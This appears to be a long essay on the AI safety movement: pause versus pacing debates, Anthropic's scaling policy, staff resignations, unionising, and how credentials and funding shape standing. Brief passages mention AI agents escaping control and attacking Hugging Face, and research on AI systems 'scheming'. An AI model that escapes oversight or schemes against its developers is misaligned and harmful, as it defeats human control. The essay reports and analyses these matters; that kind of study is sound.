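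Competition for staff gives employees some influence before they start work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls the wider strategy a "race to the top". Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts good people.

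Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks AI companies listen to their staff partly out of fear. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that a company whose employees decide they are working for "the bad guys" will struggle to keep them or hire others. He therefore wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out. If he is right, changing companies from the inside requires some people to resign, because companies take complaints more seriously from staff who might really leave.

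### The charge that safety staff make the race respectable

Holly Elmore rejects the whole strategy. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023, and now runs PauseAI US, which seeks an international treaty to pause frontier development until it is safe to continue. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of her organisation, reports that she told him, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She thinks respected safety researchers who join a frontier company lend legitimacy to a race they should be trying to stop.

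The first half of this charge is hard to deny, because Amodei's own account of hiring depends on it. If people join Anthropic because it looks responsible, then each well-known safety researcher on the staff makes it easier to recruit the next engineer, including engineers who will make the models more capable. Nobody has measured whether this help with recruiting outweighs the improvements that safety staff win. Elmore has criticized individuals as well as companies. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic.

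Carlsmith is in one respect an awkward example for Elmore, because his case shows that employees can discuss restraint in public and keep their jobs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) says that a developer of advanced AI needs to be able to build each new level of capability safely, judge how dangerous it is, and hold development back when safety requires it. The essay is about the last of these. He published it under his own name while working at Anthropic, and said that he was speaking only for himself. This doesn't answer Elmore's objection, which is to what his employment does for the company, whatever he writes.

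She has made similar attacks on Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Shapira, none of whom works for a frontier company. She has also argued for sending employees of AI companies to prison. Shapira says in the notes to *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that he increasingly agrees with her about prison, but he also warned that the movement was becoming a "circular firing squad".

Wiblin offers better evidence for her side, although he wants more pressure inside companies and she wants people out of them. He reports that Anthropic, which presents itself as wanting regulation, quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous training run. The Commerce Secretary would have had to sign off personally on a detailed case, take it to a single court in Washington and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order to stop would have lapsed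 after 45 days. Whatever Anthropic's safety staff thought of the draft, they didn't stop the company from circulating it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tests both arguments. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In a sentence quoted by the campaign site *Do not accept*, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level. That sentence doesn't mention rivals, so on its face Anthropic was promising to stop unilaterally.

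Moderates saw this as a great success. A company had agreed in writing to a condition under which it would stop, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks of their own. It looked like the race to the top that Anthropic's founders had hoped for.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to *Do not accept*, Anthropic's reason was that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment.

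A company that objects to stopping alone might still promise to stop if everyone else does. Protesters from StopTheRace.ai planned to ask for this promise outside the companies' offices on 21 March. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read in the rationalist community, thought the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mostly raise awareness. According to his *Open Thread 424*, Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not explicitly commit to it. The organisers left Google DeepMind out of the protest because Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar.

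At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied, adding that the coordination would be hard. This was his opinion and didn't bind Google DeepMind. Shapira's *Special Report* describes how one of the company's policy leads later answered talk of a coordinated slowdown with a mocking meme, which left people unsure whether Hassabis spoke for the company. Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive to work on wider questions about AGI and its governance, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*.

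Radicals had predicted that a company would keep its promises until doing so required a large sacrifice, and the policy's history fits that prediction well. That history also weakens the case for the more ambitious inside strategy, in which staff persuade a company to bind itself. It weakens the case for Shlegeris's modest version less, since he expects companies to accept measures that require little sacrifice, and halting in the middle of a race requires about as much as any measure could. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz says it has done so sometimes but not always.

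### Pacing in place of a pause

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which argues against the idea. The wording suits people who mean to keep their jobs, because it requests the means to slow down but leaves open when anyone should use them. But it singles out the automation of AI research, the part of the companies' plans that gradualists have most reason to fear.

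Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Tribune reports that an unnamed Anthropic engineer, probably Coxon, put the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade above 10 per cent. Campaign groups gained sign-ups after Coxon left. In November, the month Anthropic went public, he pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The pledge makes it harder to accuse him of waiting to get rich before speaking out. David Robinson, a safety official at OpenAI, also resigned. He said the risks were much larger than "a single nuclear power station melting down", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*.

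Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower development of frontier models until developers can credibly control them, citing the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by AI agents. He wanted independent evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards that the industry would set through a new organisation, and cooperation among democracies and with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). By November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators". Evaluators are the least demanding of the three measures, and a moderate would have expected the companies to adopt them first.

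The Tribune's writer welcomed the essay but distrusted its author's interests. Companies that profit from selling AI would help decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and Amodei was making his offer while pressure for regulation was growing in Congress and the states. American antitrust law might also forbid competitors from agreeing to limit production.

PauseAI objects to pacing because it wants a halt. The kind of treaty PauseAI US wants would stop frontier development and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restart it. Pacing lets development continue at a speed the companies help to set, and a slower race can still end in a superintelligence that nobody controls. Pacing is also politically risky, because a government that has agreed to it may feel that it has dealt with the problem. Elmore discusses the difference between the two demands with Shapira in the episode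 in which she criticises Yudkowsky.

Amodei made this explicit in a sequel on 30 November. He wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he added, "we would stop". This promise depends on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 promise depended on whether it had certain safeguards in place, which outsiders could at least partly check.

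The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction. Amodei seemed to think that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks that reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

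Opponents of an early pause argue that it would shrink the lead and so leave less time to be careful later, when care matters most. How much a country's lead would shrink if it slowed down alone is a factual question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies move fast partly because they learn from American models and methods. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't do this. If the United States limited computing power or automated research, it would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If American companies held back each model for six months of tests, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. This weakens the case against slowing down alone, but it doesn't answer Lifland's criticism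 of Amodei's position, because even 14 months is much less than "many years".

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

By early November, between Amodei's two essays, Alexander had published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a view he thought was spreading among rationalists and effective altruists. By his definition, which Mowshowitz reproduced in a reply on 2 November, supporters of SURA hold that companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously should stop at once, whatever anyone else does. A company should stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit even if they work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to carry on.

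Alexander supports a pause that everyone joins. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter patiently proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps shouting that America can't pause unilaterally. The people he criticises in *Against SURA* come much closer to advocating a unilateral pause.

Alexander divides the possible futures into Plan A, in which the world agrees to a pause, and Plan C, in which it doesn't and companies build superintelligence anyway. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably not happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C going well. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats, while Plan C needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously. If all of those people resign, the colleagues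 who worry least will build superintelligence. Alexander therefore wants the community to work for a pause while also preparing for its failure. He accuses SURA's supporters of sacrificing those preparations to the pursuit of a pause, and he thinks they also make a pause less likely.

Alexander is fairly optimistic about the fallback. His overall p(doom) is 25 per cent, and he gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this "extremely wild" and couldn't see how a company with a lead of six to twelve months could expect to solve alignment by itself. Alexander explained that he expects the real world to go worse than a really good Plan C, so he assumed that such a plan would carry a bit less than half of his overall risk.

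### The replies

Mowshowitz conceded what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope of survival lies in Plan C. He also agreed that the world as a whole should work for a pause while preparing for its failure, but he doesn't think it follows that every person or group should do both. Plan C would suffer if everyone who cared about alignment left, but he thinks the effect of a few more departures could go either way, and he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He considers it obvious that people who quit a major company and raise the alarm do some good. Common Dreams describes a lawsuit that is one piece of evidence for this. Advocacy groups are asking a San Francisco court to halt the development of new models, and their complaint cites the resignations.

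He also denied that the community had reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and called the full version rare, though neither he nor Alexander has counted. He thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, but the moral one is not. He believes it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and that the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" doesn't make it any less wrong. In his view, a person might still decide to do it after weighing the pros and cons, but shouldn't pretend that it is innocent.

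Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied on 3 November that Alexander had criticized the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which one frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing rules for an entire industry, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. Its researchers keep their jobs and move to alignment or product work. If the pause doesn't lead anyone else to pause, the company resumes training.

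This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company stays in the race if its example fails. Irving also disputes the common belief that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than an actual pause. To keep such a promise, a company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. He has a point, but his own proposal partly shares this problem, because the paused company must eventually decide whether anyone has followed.

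In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes as a disappointed admirer of Alexander, whose essays of the 2010s taught him to prefer methods that would leave the world better off if everyone used them. One of those essays distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate. Buterin thinks Plan C is the first kind. Under this plan, the companies that care about alignment race ahead, pause among themselves when the danger becomes acute, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. Any group that believed in its own goodness could adopt the plan, and each would have reason to fear the rest. Buterin says that in practice the plan amounts to the same thing as the nationalist argument for racing, though its tone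 is gentler. He claims only medium confidence in his view, and says anyone with more than that about the future of AI is "totally crazy".

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said he would prefer a pause that included governments or, as a second choice, one among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces this part of the reply. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, found Alexander's position distasteful but didn't want the number of people attacking it to settle the argument. The reply weakens Buterin's comparison, since a nationalist who wants to win has no reason to try for an agreement first. But if the bargaining fails, Alexander's preferred companies would still be racing, and Buterin's description would fit them.

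### How two people can judge the same resignation differently

A simple calculation, which nobody in the debate proposed, illustrates how much of this quarrel comes from different estimates.

Suppose that the chance of a global pause is *p*. The risk of catastrophe is *a* if the pause happens and *c* if it doesn't. A safety researcher resigns in public. The publicity raises the chance of a pause by *d*, but her company loses someone who might have caught a dangerous fault, so the risk without a pause rises by *e*. Before she resigns, the total risk is

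*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

and afterwards it is

(*p* + *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* − *d*)(*c* + *e*).

Subtracting one from the other shows that her resignation lowers the total risk only if

*d* > (1 − *p*)*e* / (*c* − *a* + *e*).

The fraction is the harm she does in futures where no pause was coming anyway, divided by how much safer the world is with a pause than with a race.

Two observers might differ only over *c*, which one puts at 25 per cent, close to Alexander's overall estimate, and the other at 95 per cent. Both put the chance of a pause at 10 per cent and the risk under a pause at 5 per cent, and think her departure adds 2 percentage points to the risk without a pause.

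| | Risk without a pause: 25% | Risk without a pause: 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk before she resigns | 23.0% | 86.0% |
| Rise in the chance of a pause needed to justify resigning | 8.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Total risk if the chance of a pause rises by 4 points | 23.9% | 84.1% |

If the optimist and the pessimist agree that her resignation makes a pause 4 percentage points more likely, the optimist will conclude that she has made the world slightly more dangerous, and the pessimist that she has made it safer.

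One person's departure would hardly change any of these numbers by a whole point, and for very small effects the ratio of *d* to *e* is what matters. The optimist needs the chance of a pause to rise 4.5 times as much as the risk without one, while the pessimist needs the two to rise about equally. Even this probably understates the gap, because someone who thinks the race is 95 per cent likely to end in disaster believes there is little safety left for her to take away. If her departure destroys the same share of humanity's remaining chance in both cases, the pessimist's threshold falls from 2.0 points to about 0.13.

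The replies to Alexander can be read as disputes about the other variables. Irving's limited pause is meant to shrink *e*. If a pause adds only half a point to the risk, the optimist's threshold drops from 8.2 points to 2.2, so a person with Alexander's p(doom) might support Irving's proposal and still oppose mass resignations. Mowshowitz suspects that *e* is often zero or negative, in which case any rise in the chance of a pause is a gain. Alexander thinks that SURA may lower the chance of a pause, and if so it fails at any plausible value of *c*. It also matters who resigns. When an engineer who makes models more capable leaves, the company slows down, which most radicals would count as a benefit. Alexander might not, because he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead.

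The calculation omits a slowdown short of a full pause, which is what Amodei proposes, and assumes that every pause is equally safe, however governments arrive at it. Most importantly, it counts only the risk of catastrophe. Elmore thinks that making superintelligence a little safer doesn't justify a researcher's helping to build it, just as most people wouldn't take a job in a poison factory to improve its labelling. Someone who believes they have a duty not to help build superintelligence could accept every number in the table and still resign.

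### Staying and organising

The model also assumes that the researcher acts alone. Alexander wrote afterwards that the argument hadn't settled whether worried employees should quit, but it had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. Those who plan to stay are increasingly interested in labour movement methods. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already supports some of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that these employees have unusually strong bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate with a dozen of its best if they threatened to leave, whereas a coffee chain could replace its baristas. Alexander reads American law as giving some protection to two employees who act together, even without an official union. He says they can strike over working conditions without being fired for it, and that many safety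 questions count as working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or the size of the safety team. Recursive self-improvement counts too, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs, so it might also worry colleagues who have never thought about extinction.

Alexander's most interesting suggestion addresses the problem that defeated Anthropic's original promise. Executives who agree with their competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, and an executive who slows down alone may lose the race. Alexander says that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. If OpenAI ordered its researchers to adopt a design that was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise do it first, the researchers could arrange a conditional pause themselves by calling their counterparts at Anthropic and asking whether they would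 strike too. Employees of rival companies signed the same request in the July letter, but striking would be a much bigger commitment, particularly now that some hold shares they can sell.

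## How credentials and funding confer standing

Most people can't judge for themselves whether a company is about to lose control of an AI system, so they have to decide whom to believe. In most sciences they can go by university posts and peer-reviewed papers. AI safety grew up mostly outside universities, with money from a handful of donors, and people in the field worked out their own ways of deciding who deserves a hearing.

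### A field that trains its own experts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later that the community behind these choices also influences how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

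The researchers studied four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge: forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its forums both recruit people and share the papers that convince them. Members then take jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community continues to contribute to the wider debate. Funding sped up its growth, including large grants in 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The community carried on after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

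This account explains well where people came from, but it could suggest that they all want the same thing. Yudkowsky and Christiano both became known through LessWrong, yet they still disagree about what developers can learn from weaker systems. Ahmed has since become harsher. The notes to a podcast interview, Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a field that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, and trace much of that urgency to American hostility to China. That explanation fits people who want the United States to win the AI race, but it fits PauseAI US badly because the group wants an international treaty.

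The field has also grown a great deal. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in or soon after November 2025. Governments have begun to pay for research too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from an alignment fund that the institute and its partners have brought to £27 million.

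Many newcomers still enter the field through the same few routes. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the largest companies and in government institutes. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.

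Personal ties matter in hiring as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. The magazine's reporter found that most safety researchers around San Francisco have close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier company. This criticism is more credible because the magazine's main funder is Coefficient, which makes the magazine part of the circle it describes.

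These ties probably affect what people study. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, became so popular that university researchers complained that trainees were reinventing existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems with ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language saw it too readily. These researchers take the danger of scheming seriously, but they object that most of the papers reporting it come from a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors who have argued that superintelligence could arrive soon.

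### Who checks the work

A small circle can still get things right if outsiders check its claims, but Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that they seldom do. Navaie starts from a difference in what researchers need to prove. Someone building a better image classifier has to show that it usually works, while someone claiming that a system is safe has to show that certain things won't happen, even when an adversary or the system itself is trying to bring them about. A score of 99.9 per cent is excellent for a classifier, but for a safety claim the remaining 0.1 per cent may include a catastrophe.

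In July 2026 he proposed a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. A four-level disclosure scale would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details while allowing someone to check their work. The code is meant to let reviewers, funders and oversight bodies audit the evidence for a claim, but it would not certify any system as safe.

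Navaie tested part of his diagnosis on ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

The sample was only ten papers, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of independent verification runs from zero to 27.8 per cent. Navaie thinks that is low enough to show that the practice isn't common. But he coded all the papers himself and had no mainstream machine-learning papers for comparison, so the pilot doesn't show that safety research is checked less well than the rest of the field. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

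Navaie's principles would place the greatest burden on people who say a system is safe, because he wants reviewers to treat each such claim as false until it has survived severe tests. PauseAI US would put a similar burden on anyone who wanted to restart frontier development. But Navaie's proposal is about how researchers document their evidence, so a moderate could adopt all of it without supporting a halt. He also expects that a laboratory that is alone in adopting his principles will bear costs that its rivals avoid.

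### Prizes, access and argument

Until recently, most academics considered people who worried about existential risk "very fringe", David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to being suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Hinton and Bengio changed this attitude more than any argument did. Justen credits such scientists with expanding the movement well beyond LessWrong and Open Philanthropy after ChatGPT came out. Their authority carries weight outside their field because legislators who don't understand neural networks still know what a Nobel Prize is. But they earned that authority by making AI work, and nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligence would do.

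A university post carries less standing inside the industry. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford. Justen reports that 71 per cent of new AI PhDs go to companies and 20 per cent into academia, and that people in industry often consider academics out of touch if they doubt that AGI is near. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they need a company job to work on the best models, although some employees have hardly more access than a professor.

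METR's authority depends on access to AI companies. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating relied on internal data, much of which the company then kept out of the published findings. Such an evaluator knows more than its readers but needs the company's permission to tell them, and it may lose future access if the company regrets the last evaluation. Government institutes can also gain standing from testing models, without relying on private donors.

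Company researchers have the best access, but they are often the least free to discuss what they see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both sources are unnamed, but if they are right, OpenAI's published research gives too rosy a picture.

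Yudkowsky has no degree, prize or access to unreleased models. He built his authority by writing, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, and many prominent researchers credit him with drawing them into the field. On the forums he inspired, people still earn standing largely through their writing. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say a professional job in alignment is not enough.

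This kind of standing is hard to transfer to other communities. Krueger wrote in 2023 that some established academics read LessWrong's more confident claims and conclude that its users are on "mount stupid", the point at which people know least but are most confident. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy. Some have the better reason that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI research.

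Still, Yudkowsky's arguments have reached people with money and power directly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's work in 2008, was persuaded, and became one of the field's largest donors, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced the congressman Greg Casar. But Elmore told Shapira that Yudkowsky behaves in ways that alienate the people her campaign needs.

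### What a job at Anthropic added

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said little that was new. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, warned that his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to iDNES.cz's *Příběh mužem který odešel z Anthropiku, aby svět varoval před AI*, he believed he had given away no secrets and had only said publicly what researchers discuss in private. Yudkowsky had made a more extreme prediction in *Time* three years earlier.

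Congress was much more receptive after Coxon resigned. A few weeks earlier, Shapira had joined calls with senior congressional staff who ruled out a treaty and barely understood what had happened at Hugging Face. After the resignation, staff asked Shapira how much money the government's AI safety institute should get. Elmore's volunteers visited Congress about four days after the resignation, and offices were suddenly asking them for details of possible legislation. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged to meet one representative, but about six attended and asked how much time was left.

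Elmore has a Harvard doctorate, but it is in evolutionary biology and had never brought this kind of access. Coxon had worked at the company he was accusing, so nobody could say he didn't know how its staff talked. He had also given up a job to speak. It is hard to separate these two reasons for believing him. His timing also helped, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before. Elmore thinks pressure had been building for years and the resignation only added the last of it. All three witnesses want AI development stopped, and may remember the change as sharper than it was. But Mowshowitz also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before.

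Coxon's case is awkward for Elmore's view that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic. He was useful to her campaign because he had once taken the kind of job she tells people to refuse. If everyone who shared her fears had refused such jobs, none of them could have quit one in protest.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving explains that better models had made safety experiments more practical, so the field now lacked money and people rather than promising ideas.

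Tallinn is the other large donor with a long record. ERR puts his fortune at around $12 billion and his gifts to AI safety at about $170 million. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators how to divide his money. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*), up from $19.86 million a year earlier (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). It planned $10–20 million for the main part of the 2026 round, but it often exceeds its estimates.

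MIRI, which wants AI development shut down, is much smaller than these donors. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, a twentieth of what Coefficient gave to technical safety alone in 2025.

Both donors have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Justen reports that Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, invested early and in early 2025 reportedly moved a stake now worth more than $500 million into a non-profit outside Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, joined the company in January 2025.

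Tallinn was another early investor and stood to make billions from Anthropic's flotation, according to ERR News, citing the *WSJ*. His friends say he believes that if he hadn't invested, someone less worried about safety would have, and that he can use the returns to support safety organisations. In 2011, ten years before Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Tallinn discussed AI risk on a phone call with him and Karnofsky, and put the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits.

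There are so few large donors that one of them can do serious damage by changing its mind. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received most of its money from three sources, including the FTX fund and Open Philanthropy. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's complaint that practically all its past funders could no longer support it, or only at a much lower level. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives, has narrowed its interests. It said in *An update from Good Ventures* that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term, so an organisation outside its chosen areas has to find another donor, however good its case.

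### How Tallinn's evaluators divide his money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail to show how a radical group can win a grant that most evaluators wouldn't give it. Each evaluator, called a recommender, states how useful an extra dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. A recommender might value the first $100,000 for a small group highly and the next $100,000 much less. Tallinn states in the same way how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and he can adjust the result.

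In 2025 the fund had six recommenders on its Main Track, three on its Freedom Track and three on its Fairness Track. It also created a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's valuations, and gave it some money to direct. The table shows what each recommended for five organisations. FAR.AI does technical safety research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
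|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

FAR.AI received nearly three-quarters of its money from the simulated average, which suggests that many recommenders thought reasonably well of it. MIRI got nothing from that source and almost everything from the Freedom Track. A committee that had to agree on every grant would probably have funded FAR.AI and turned MIRI down, but Tallinn's method lets a few enthusiastic recommenders fund a group even when their colleagues are unenthusiastic.

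Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help lead MIRI, were recommenders on the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Mowshowitz was one of three recommenders on the Freedom Track. Having two MIRI leaders as recommenders looks like an obvious conflict of interest, and because recommenders discuss applications with one another, the table can't rule out that the two had some influence.

Most of MIRI's grant, about $1.39 million, was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. The fund gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost in the evaluation, partly because it wants them to depend less on Tallinn.

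Reputation probably counts for a good deal in this process. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he spent far more than the required hours on the process but still lacked time to investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Applicants whose work the recommenders already know have an advantage over equally good applicants they don't know.

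### Whether funders favour moderates

The effective altruist who placed most of his movement in Camp A thought that either investments in Anthropic had corrupted the movement's donors or the donors were engaging in wishful thinking about technology. The donors do have financial ties to Anthropic, but that doesn't show that those ties decided any particular grant.

Coefficient describes its policy differently. Berger writes that it has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well and supports a range of work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". He also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors. He sees Coefficient's established practice of funding anything cost-effective enough, regardless of strategy, as a strength, but he now wants to balance that openness with more ambitious goals.

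A policy of spreading bets could favour moderates even if Coefficient applied it honestly. Better monitoring of AI agents is useful whether or not governments agree to a pause. A campaign for a ban is much less useful if the ban never comes, and some people think it would do harm by letting China catch up. A grantmaker who wants work that looks good on many views of the future will therefore choose monitoring more often, even if the value of Anthropic's shares has no influence on the decision. Radicals who think every future without a halt ends in disaster will see little sense in spreading bets.

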